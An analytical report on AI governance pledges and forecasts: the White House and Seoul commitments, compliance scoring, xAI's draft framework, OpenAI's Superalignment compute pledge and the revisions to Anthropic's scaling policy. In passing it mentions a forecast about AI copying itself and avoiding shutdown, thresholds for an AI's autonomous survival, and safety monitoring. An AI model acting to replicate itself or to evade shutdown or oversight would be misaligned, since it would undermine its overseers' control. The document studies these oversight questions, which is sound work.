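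The multipliers are also unreliable. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this question did well partly because one respondent held a strong opinion about it, and every question in the study had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it.

The study ranked questions by *value of information*, which is how much the answer should change a forecaster's estimate on average, weighted by how likely each answer is. A question about a spectacular event that almost certainly won't happen therefore gets a low score. The answer to the question about basic freedoms would remove 3.55 percent of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The answer to their best question, about AI causing many deaths by 2050 without an effective response, would remove 6.34 percent. None of the ten popular questions from forecasting websites reached 0.3 percent. Many of those were about AI's abilities,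 such as whether it will pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to be mistaken for a person in conversation. These superforecasters did not think such questions had much to do with extinction.

### How much the near term can settle

Even if all of these results are right, the best short-term questions may still tell people very little about extinction, as a follow-up study suggests. In the spring of 2023 the institute brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks looking for events by 2030 that would change their minds. By the end, the worried group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the skeptics' estimate had risen from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent.

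One of the strongest questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But one of the top questions was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical skeptic, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

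The two groups disagreed mostly about later events. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a huge fall in population or well-being within the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the skeptics put it at 30 percent. A p(doom) with no date or definition would have made the two groups seem to nearly agree.

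The institute replies that when people disagree this strongly, no single question is likely to reduce the disagreement much, because if one could, they would already disagree less. This explains why the figure is only 5 percent, but the figure is still small. Several questions together might reduce the disagreement more, but the events are probably related, and the study did not measure how closely. For instance, if METR found an AI that could copy itself, a later report of AI seeking power would be less surprising and would add less information.

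A better reply is that value of information is the wrong test for a warning. A smoke alarm has almost no effect on a household's plans on an average night, because it almost never goes off, but it is still worth having. The skeptics generally weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views. If a yes answer to a question would multiply their estimate by 13, the question is worth watching even if the answer will probably be no. Some of these events, such as AI stopping millions of people from voting, would also be worth preventing even if they had nothing to do with extinction.

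Governments and donors may be able to act before the gap closes. When the institute asked tournament participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different risks to humanity, both experts and superforecasters gave the largest share to reducing risks from AI.

Readers can also use conditional forecasts to hold the forecasters to account, as with Christiano's written promise to change his mind. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether people revise their estimates as they said they would. A skeptic who promised to multiply an estimate by 13 but leaves it unchanged will have to explain why, as will a worried expert who sees none of the expected warning signs but stays just as worried.

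## The White House and Seoul pledges of 2023 and 2024

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, but a company's promise about its next AI model ought to be easier to check. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed with the Biden administration on a set of voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight things they promised to do:

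1. Have people inside and outside the company attack models to find dangerous abilities and other faults, which is known as red-teaming.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Invest in protecting the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop ways for users to tell whether sound or images come from AI.
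6. Publish reports on models' abilities, limits and appropriate uses.
7. Prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

### Loose verbs and a loose scope

The security promise is to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", which almost any spending would satisfy. The explanation under the heading is firmer, since it restricts model weights to people whose jobs require access and calls for a program to detect insider threats. But that program only has to match the protection a company gives its other valuable secrets, so a company that guards all its secrets badly could still keep the promise.

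Another promise is to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", but the text doesn't specify what this research should take priority over. Companies also "commit generally" to five aims, including "protecting children".

The promise about reports has a much better verb. Companies will "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The trouble is the scope, which covers only models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, every leading model since then is covered. If it means the day of each release, a company that always stays slightly behind the leader never owes anyone a report. When the second group of companies signed, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary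 Commitments to the White House?*

The commitments took effect immediately, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text set no deadline for any task, gave no measure of success, and named no one to judge compliance.

The White House had some reason to leave out detailed tests. Its text calls the testing of models "an open area of scientific inquiry" and presents the pledges as a first step toward binding rules. Detailed tests written in July 2023 might have been obsolete within a year. Even without such tests, the companies could have promised to report after six months on what they had done about each commitment, as Wang and colleagues recommend for future pledges.

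### Thirty indicators for sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues decided what would count as keeping the commitments after the companies had made them. They scored each company one or zero on 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the commitments. They split the promise about societal risks, for example, into four indicators, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and publish something showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

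Wang and colleagues counted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score. Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each decision. All four then discussed the cases where the two scorers disagreed.

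The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking of AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
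| Public reports | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with major problems | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because the study gave full credit to the half of them that made no models producing such content. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Without these default points, the share of points awarded to all companies falls from 53 to 50 percent. Marking would remain the highest-scoring area, since the companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent on it.

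The average score for the security of model weights is also uncertain. The paper's abstract gives 17 percent and its results section gives 23, either of which is the lowest for any area. The figures differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, has all three points in the paper's table of scores but also appears in its list of companies with none.

### What the scores measure

Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information. A zero on any of the 23 indicators for the other seven means that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence, and the company may have kept its promise privately. Anthropic lost a point on security because its policy described tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to model weights. A company may also have good reasons to keep such details private, since publishing them could help thieves. The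 low score for security is therefore strong evidence that outsiders can't check this promise, but weak evidence that companies are breaking it.

The method can also make companies look better than they are. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether the pledges changed companies' behavior. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but would have done so anyway to sell the models.

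The scores depended a good deal on the scorers' judgment. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 decisions, or 24 percent, and the paper names ambiguous wording as a core reason. Since they awarded about half of the points, two people guessing at random would have disagreed on about half of the decisions. Some of the final decisions could easily have gone the other way, such as the decision that Adobe's research on fairness in AI was not safety research.

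Wang and colleagues also chose to count every indicator equally, which gives public reports three and a half times the weight of rewards for outsiders. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the average falls to 49 percent and Microsoft overtakes Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic still lead and Apple is still last. The rough order of the companies is therefore more reliable than the percentages. Wang and colleagues published their reasons for all 480 decisions, so a company that thinks its score is unfair can point to the decision it disputes.

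### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats most of the White House list, including the promises to "invest" and "prioritize". But each company also promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by a deadline, the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

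In the Seoul text, companies promised to write if-then commitments. Each company's framework had to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how the company chose those thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. Companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

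One sentence comes close to passing the clairvoyance test: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the text doesn't specify who decides whether a risk is intolerable. Companies should take advice from "trusted actors", including their governments "as appropriate". They may withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and presumably the companies themselves decide what is disproportionate.

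No official body judged whether the companies had met the commitments, so The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, did. It found that, after the deadline, six of the sixteen companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. The Midas Project (2025) also graded the companies, giving Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and six companies an F.

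Another judge could have counted differently, because the text doesn't define "safety framework". METR (2025) noted that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents" in response to the commitments, but did not include them in its analysis. Some of the frameworks published on time were also heavily qualified. Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organizations did too.

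### xAI's draft

Elon Musk's company xAI dated its framework February 10, the deadline, and marked every page "draft". xAI (2025) expected it to apply to "future models not currently in development", which excluded both the Grok models already in use and any it was then building.

The draft did not set thresholds either. Its tables listed tests of dangerous knowledge, with "X%" in place of each limit and an example beside it. The example was 15 percent for a test of practical laboratory work with viruses, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent and the best AI models scored 35.4 percent. That limit would have been demanding, because Grok with its safeguards on would have had to score far below what other models could do. But xAI left the choice of tests and thresholds to a future version, and said it might release a model that failed a test if the expected benefits outweighed the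 risks.

The company had therefore published a safety framework by the summit, as the Seoul text required, but had not decided what risk it would consider intolerable, which the framework was meant to define. The Midas Project counted it among the ten companies that had not met every part of the commitment. A slightly more precise promise, for instance that each company's framework would include at least one numerical threshold and apply to its most capable model on the market, would have left no room for argument.

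xAI also set itself a deadline by planning an updated version "within three months". xAI repeated those words in a second draft dated February 20, so the update was due on either May 10 or May 20. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that The Midas Project had noticed when the earlier date passed. In July the company released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). The version of the framework in which xAI dropped the draft label is dated August 20, three months late even by the later deadline, and it describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". xAI published another framework on December 31.

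Because the deadline was a specific date in May, anyone could see without a rubric or a panel that it had been missed. But exposure was the only penalty, and the framework was still not finished until August.

### When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro and called it the most capable yet. It did not publish a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with the White House and Seoul pledges and a 2023 code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies. Google told them that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

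On April 3, TIME reported, Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, gave a fuller explanation. Doshi said the model was an "experimental" release, which Google would offer in a limited way to learn from users' feedback, and that Google would publish a model card when the finished version came out. Google had already used this category for an earlier model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes as "released as an experimental model only".

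The explanation is reasonable for a small trial, since a report on a model that is about to change will soon be outdated. But days earlier, Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its hundreds of millions of free users. It published a short model card 22 days after the release and followed on April 28 with a 17-page update that gave results of specific tests. The tests showed "significant" improvements in the model's abilities in areas such as hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level. A longer report appeared in late June.

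In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They argued that calling a model experimental did not free Google from its obligations once the public could use it. Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. Fortune reported that Google had earlier called the suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

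The critics have the better argument about the word "release". The White House text refers to "public releases", and a model that anyone can use for free is public in any ordinary sense. But that doesn't prove that Google broke its promise. Google did publish a report, which satisfies the promise even though it was late, because neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline.

Google's record is weaker on the Seoul signatories' promise to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help to assess their models. Google's April update mentioned outside testers without naming them. The company declined to answer earlier questions and told TIME only in August that the testers included the UK institute and three private organizations. It also disclosed that the institute received the model only after its release. The Seoul text allows this, since it calls for outside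 evaluations only "as appropriate", but people who read about "rigorous safety checks" by a government institute would probably assume that the checks came before the release.

The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). These changes would have settled the argument about timing, but a company could still have met the deadline with a short, uninformative report. To prevent that, the pledge would also have to list the test results that each report must include.

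Other companies relied on similar gaps. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's first card. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. That argument is correct if "frontier" in the White House pledges means the frontier on the day of release.

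### The pledges in 2026

Both sets of pledges formally remain in effect. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the White House commitments. They were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, but the text doesn't specify whose regulations. A company could therefore argue that California's safety law or the European Union's AI Act has already ended them.

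The Seoul commitments have no end date, and two of the original signatories appear to be more than a year late in publishing their frameworks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu.ai, still had not published a framework. It also urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one.

The Seoul commitments are only one of the 37 indicators on the institute's scorecard. Seven reviewers graded nine companies, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give the evidence. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed. The top four companies are in nearly the same order as in the study by Wang and colleagues, where they scored between 67 and 83 percent. The grades look much harsher than those scores because the reviewers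 judged whether a company's practices were good enough rather than whether it had kept its promises.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check each decision as they can with Wang and colleagues' scores. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish their models' weights, arguing that its customers add the safety controls they need.

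Scores from different years are hard to compare if the questions change. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, raised its standards, so a company could score lower than before without having become more secretive. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition of its index and added two.

The institute's most serious finding concerns the promise not to build or release a model whose risks are intolerable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul promise has no exception for competitors, so these changes look like a breach. But the text allows companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve, as long as they explain the changes publicly. Since the promise is in paragraph IV, the text,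 read literally, lets a company give up its most important promise by publishing its reasons.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, provided that leading companies in several countries, including China, all stopped at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither company defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

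## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power

On July 5, 2023, in the same month that it signed the White House pledges, OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the work 20 percent of its *compute*, meaning its AI chips and the time available on them. The team closed after less than eleven months, and people who knew its work say it never received anything close to that amount.

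OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the pledge. In the summary, OpenAI promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the body, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for research on superintelligence alignment. Alignment here means getting AI systems to follow human intent.

People soon restated the pledge without the words "to date". The South China Morning Post wrote of compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Both versions make it easy to forget that the pledge was about the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, which was bound to look small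 within a few years.

### Five sizes of one promise

The size of the pledge depends heavily on how it is read, as an invented example shows. Suppose that OpenAI's chips can do 100 units of work in the first year, and that its capacity then triples every year. Over four years it has 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. Suppose also that by July 2023 it had signed contracts for 1,000 of these: 100 in the first year, then 200, 300 and 400.

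| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of the compute under contract | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 200 | 5% |
| A fifth of everything | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

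The largest total is 40 times the smallest. The first three rows differ because "compute" can mean either chips or time on them. Reserving one chip in five for four years provides 20 units every year, while setting aside a fifth of one year's chip time, to be used over four years, provides 20 units in all.

The fourth row depends on the word "secured", since companies often say they have secured chips they have ordered but not yet received. Many people remember the pledge as the last row describes it, but that reading is hard to reconcile with "to date".

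The third row seems the most natural reading. It keeps the base at July 2023, and a chip that OpenAI dedicates to a project for four years keeps working for all four. But the first row is also a reasonable reading, and the team did not know which one OpenAI meant. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team who said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or very little for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Leike and Sutskever, who are listed as having written the announcement and who stood to benefit from the promise, had not obtained a definition either.

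### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research.

About half a dozen people told Kahn that Superalignment received its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. They said researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. All of them said the team had never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In an account carried by OODA Loop, a team member likewise said that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised amount.

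Five sources told Kahn that the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, which left the team without the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source, however, said the team had been short of compute from the start.

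Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may also have spoken to other reporters. But Leike wrote under his own name that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and describing an approach that put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. In Kahn's account of their reply, they did not claim that OpenAI had kept the pledge.

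According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation found in April 2026 that the team had received only around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If this is a share of the compute OpenAI had while the team existed, it equals one or two units in the first year of the invented example. That is well below 20 units, and also below the 5 units that the smallest promise would require if OpenAI spread the compute evenly.

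Such a low figure is excusable only if the pledge is read as leaving most of the compute to the end. OpenAI's research plan gives that reading some support, because the company meant to build an automated alignment researcher first and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. But OpenAI closed the team before the first year was over, so it is hard to believe that the company was saving the compute for the team.

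The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in the spring of 2026 added little to what is known about the pledge. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, according to Piedmont Exedra. Reporters had announced the team's end in May 2024, and their dates are more reliable because they wrote at the time. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, ABC News reported. The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but its verdict has no bearing on whether OpenAI kept its compute pledge.

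The evidence is therefore strong that the team received far less than people expected, but less conclusive about whether OpenAI broke its promise, since the four years do not end until July 2027. In the invented example, 20 units are only 0.7 percent of the fourth year's capacity. If OpenAI's real capacity has grown at a similar rate, alignment research by other teams may already have used enough computing power to meet the smallest version of the pledge.

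### What else the pledge left open

OpenAI did not promise the compute to the Superalignment team, although most accounts of the pledge say so. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected "many teams to contribute". If every team's work counts, we cannot judge from the team's own share whether OpenAI kept the pledge, and moving the researchers elsewhere did not end the pledge. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a possible case for the move but thought critics had good reason to be skeptical. In practice, outsiders find it harder to track compute through a large research department than through a team of 25.

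It was also unclear which work the pledge covered. The announcement listed several kinds of research, including using AI to help people supervise other AI and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether tests would catch them. OpenAI also expected to add new areas. It described the team's work as "in addition to" its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer, which suggests that those efforts didn't count. But OpenAI also said the team's work included scaling new alignment methods "up to deployment".

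In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If that applied to everything OpenAI runs, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 units of compute, or about 17 percent. Monitoring might not count as alignment research, because it protects people from today's models, but it might count as a deployed form of AI supervising AI. Whether it is counted could decide whether OpenAI appears to spend a tiny share of its compute on alignment or nearly the whole fifth. Altman has not made it clearer what counts. He told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

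Only OpenAI's staff could check the figures, and they had reason to keep quiet. Employees who left had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticized it. Altman said that OpenAI had never used this power and would change the agreements. Outsiders have more access now. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes on-site work by four organizations, including METR. But OpenAI brought them in to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, not to check how it allocates its computing power.

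OpenAI has itself complained about a broken pledge. In its court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) said that he had promised the organization $1 billion in donations when it began, and that the promise was "never satisfied—not even close". That pledge was also imprecise. Musk had offered to "cover what anyone else doesn't provide", so the amount he owed depended on other donors, and OpenAI's account mentions no deadline. But the pledge was in dollars, a unit everyone agrees on, and OpenAI could check its bank statements to see how much it had received. The Superalignment team also knew how much compute it had received, but it didn't know how much OpenAI owed it.

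### The pledge as a forecast question

The following version has all the parts of a complete forecast question. It uses the third reading in the table, and anyone who prefers another can change the numbers.

> Will OpenAI make at least 20 percent of its July 2023 computing capacity available for superintelligence alignment research in each of the four years from July 5, 2023 to July 4, 2027?
>
> 1. July 2023 capacity is the combined peak speed of all chips that OpenAI owned or rented and could use on July 5, 2023. Chips on order do not count.
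> 2. The amount available is each chip's peak speed multiplied by the hours researchers could use it, whether or not they did, added up over all chips. The yearly minimum is 20 percent of what the July 2023 chips could supply by running at peak speed all year.
> 3. Research counts if its main purpose is to learn how to supervise, test or understand AI systems more capable than people. Experiments on weaker models count if they serve that purpose. Building, running or monitoring products does not count.
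> 4. Any OpenAI team may use the compute for projects that the leaders of Superalignment approve. If the team closes, the panel in point 6 approves projects.
> 5. An outside auditor inspects OpenAI's records and publishes the percentage for each year by the following October 1. The capacity itself may remain secret.
> 6. A panel of three people, named by August 1, 2023, settles disputes by majority vote. None of them may work for OpenAI or own shares in it.
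> 7. The answer is no as soon as the auditor reports a year below the minimum, or if OpenAI withholds its records. Otherwise it is yes on October 1, 2027. If another company takes over OpenAI, the same conditions apply to that company.

The first point favors OpenAI by leaving out chips on order, but it lets the auditor fix the figure on a single day. The second point deals with the reported use of old hardware, since an hour on a slow chip earns less credit than an hour on a fast one. It also spares researchers from running pointless experiments to use up their share.

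The panel would still have to judge the main purpose of some experiments, since a single experiment may teach researchers about superintelligence and also improve ChatGPT. But the size of the promise would already be settled, so the parties would be arguing about whether particular projects count toward it.

If Kahn's sources are right, this question would have resolved no by October 1, 2024. Journalists found out about the shortage before then, but the audit would have given the public an official percentage, which OpenAI could not have avoided by declining to comment. The wording might have helped most before any audit, because when managers refused a request for chips, Leike could have shown them how much computing power the company still owed.

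### What OpenAI would have given up

The precise version of the pledge would have constrained OpenAI most at the beginning. In the invented example, it takes a fifth of OpenAI's capacity in the first year, but only 7 percent in the second and less than 1 percent in the fourth. For the first year or two, OpenAI would have lost much of its freedom to move chips to new products and models every quarter.

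The company could argue that this freedom also serves safety. Its charter says OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal well with the effects of advanced AI, and a company that falls behind has less influence over how others build AI. Campbell disagreed in court. She accepted that commercial products needed computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

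The precise version would also have cut some of OpenAI's freedom to change its research plans. Altman and Brockman may have been right that testing new models does more good than theoretical work on future ones, but moving the compute to such tests could have broken the promise even if it made AI safer. Compute is also only a proxy for progress. The team had little of it, but in December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage still held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

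OpenAI could have kept some flexibility by reserving the right to lower the minimum after giving 90 days' public notice and its reasons. A similar provision weakens the Seoul commitments, and this one would have weakened OpenAI's pledge too. But OpenAI would have had to announce the change while Leike and Sutskever were still at the company and could respond.

A more precise pledge would also have lost OpenAI some good publicity. The announcement was partly meant to recruit leading researchers to work on the problem. A fifth of the chips OpenAI had at the time would still have been a generous offer, but a careful applicant would have asked how many chips the company expected to have in 2027.

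## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and its removal

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful AI models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with plans of its own, recommendations for the whole industry, and a few commitments that depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic published its reasons for the change, whereas OpenAI had closed its Superalignment team without saying what had become of the compute pledge, a less important promise.

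### The 2023 policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework of its kind. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess was ASL-1. Claude 2, the version then in use, was ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet seem to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it crossed either of two capability thresholds:

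- Misuse: access to the model would substantially increase the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Autonomy: the model succeeds at half of a listed set of tasks that test whether it could gather resources and survive without human help.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing one, it would have to show that leading experts could not get seriously dangerous help from it.

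Anthropic also planned to detect a dangerous model during training. It would run tests every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It set the warning level a factor of six below the dangerous level, so a model that fell just short of the warning level at one test would still be below the dangerous level at the next. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to.

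In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. It repeated the sentence in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government. In the policy's list of commitments, Anthropic made the requirement explicit, writing "We commit to pause training" before a model's abilities exceeded the security around it.

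The same document let Anthropic amend the policy. The board of directors had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, and Anthropic had to publish the change before it took effect. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental, but it could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward a global catastrophe, and then only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition would not justify loosening the policy. In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

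### How the wording changed

In October 2024, along with version 2.0, Anthropic published a list of four ways in which it had not followed the letter of the first version:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without updating the policy, as one reading of the policy required.
- It had left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests.
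- In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for reporting them, since outsiders could hardly have discovered a three-day delay. All four involved provisions specific enough to check. Anthropic then loosened several of these provisions. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality, and it dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could measure it with confidence. It also turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing but no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically.

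Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the basic pledge, and still began by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But as Williams and Freund point out, this second version widened the emergency exception. If another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. The exception was in a footnote, and another footnote let the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, settle any unintended ambiguity.

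In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance. In 2023 it had left ASL-4 undefined, but committed to defining the level's tests before training an ASL-3 model. The announcement also promised to write the ASL-4 safety measures by then. In the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic said it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Anthropic did part of the work in the same update, which described two more advanced thresholds, but it left the ASL-4 safeguards for a later update that never came. In May 2025, it applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time.

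That same month, Anthropic narrowed what those safeguards had to achieve. Version 2.1 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people its security had to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which a footnote defined as people who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the threats, but the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic said the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. But an insider who posted stolen weights online would also give many people an unguarded model.

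On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The table compares three of the versions.

| Provision | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause training if safeguards are not ready | The same, unless interim measures give equal protection | Delay only in two scenarios that depend on rivals |
| Careless rivals | Substantial loosening foreseen only in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Strongest safeguards become recommendations for the industry |
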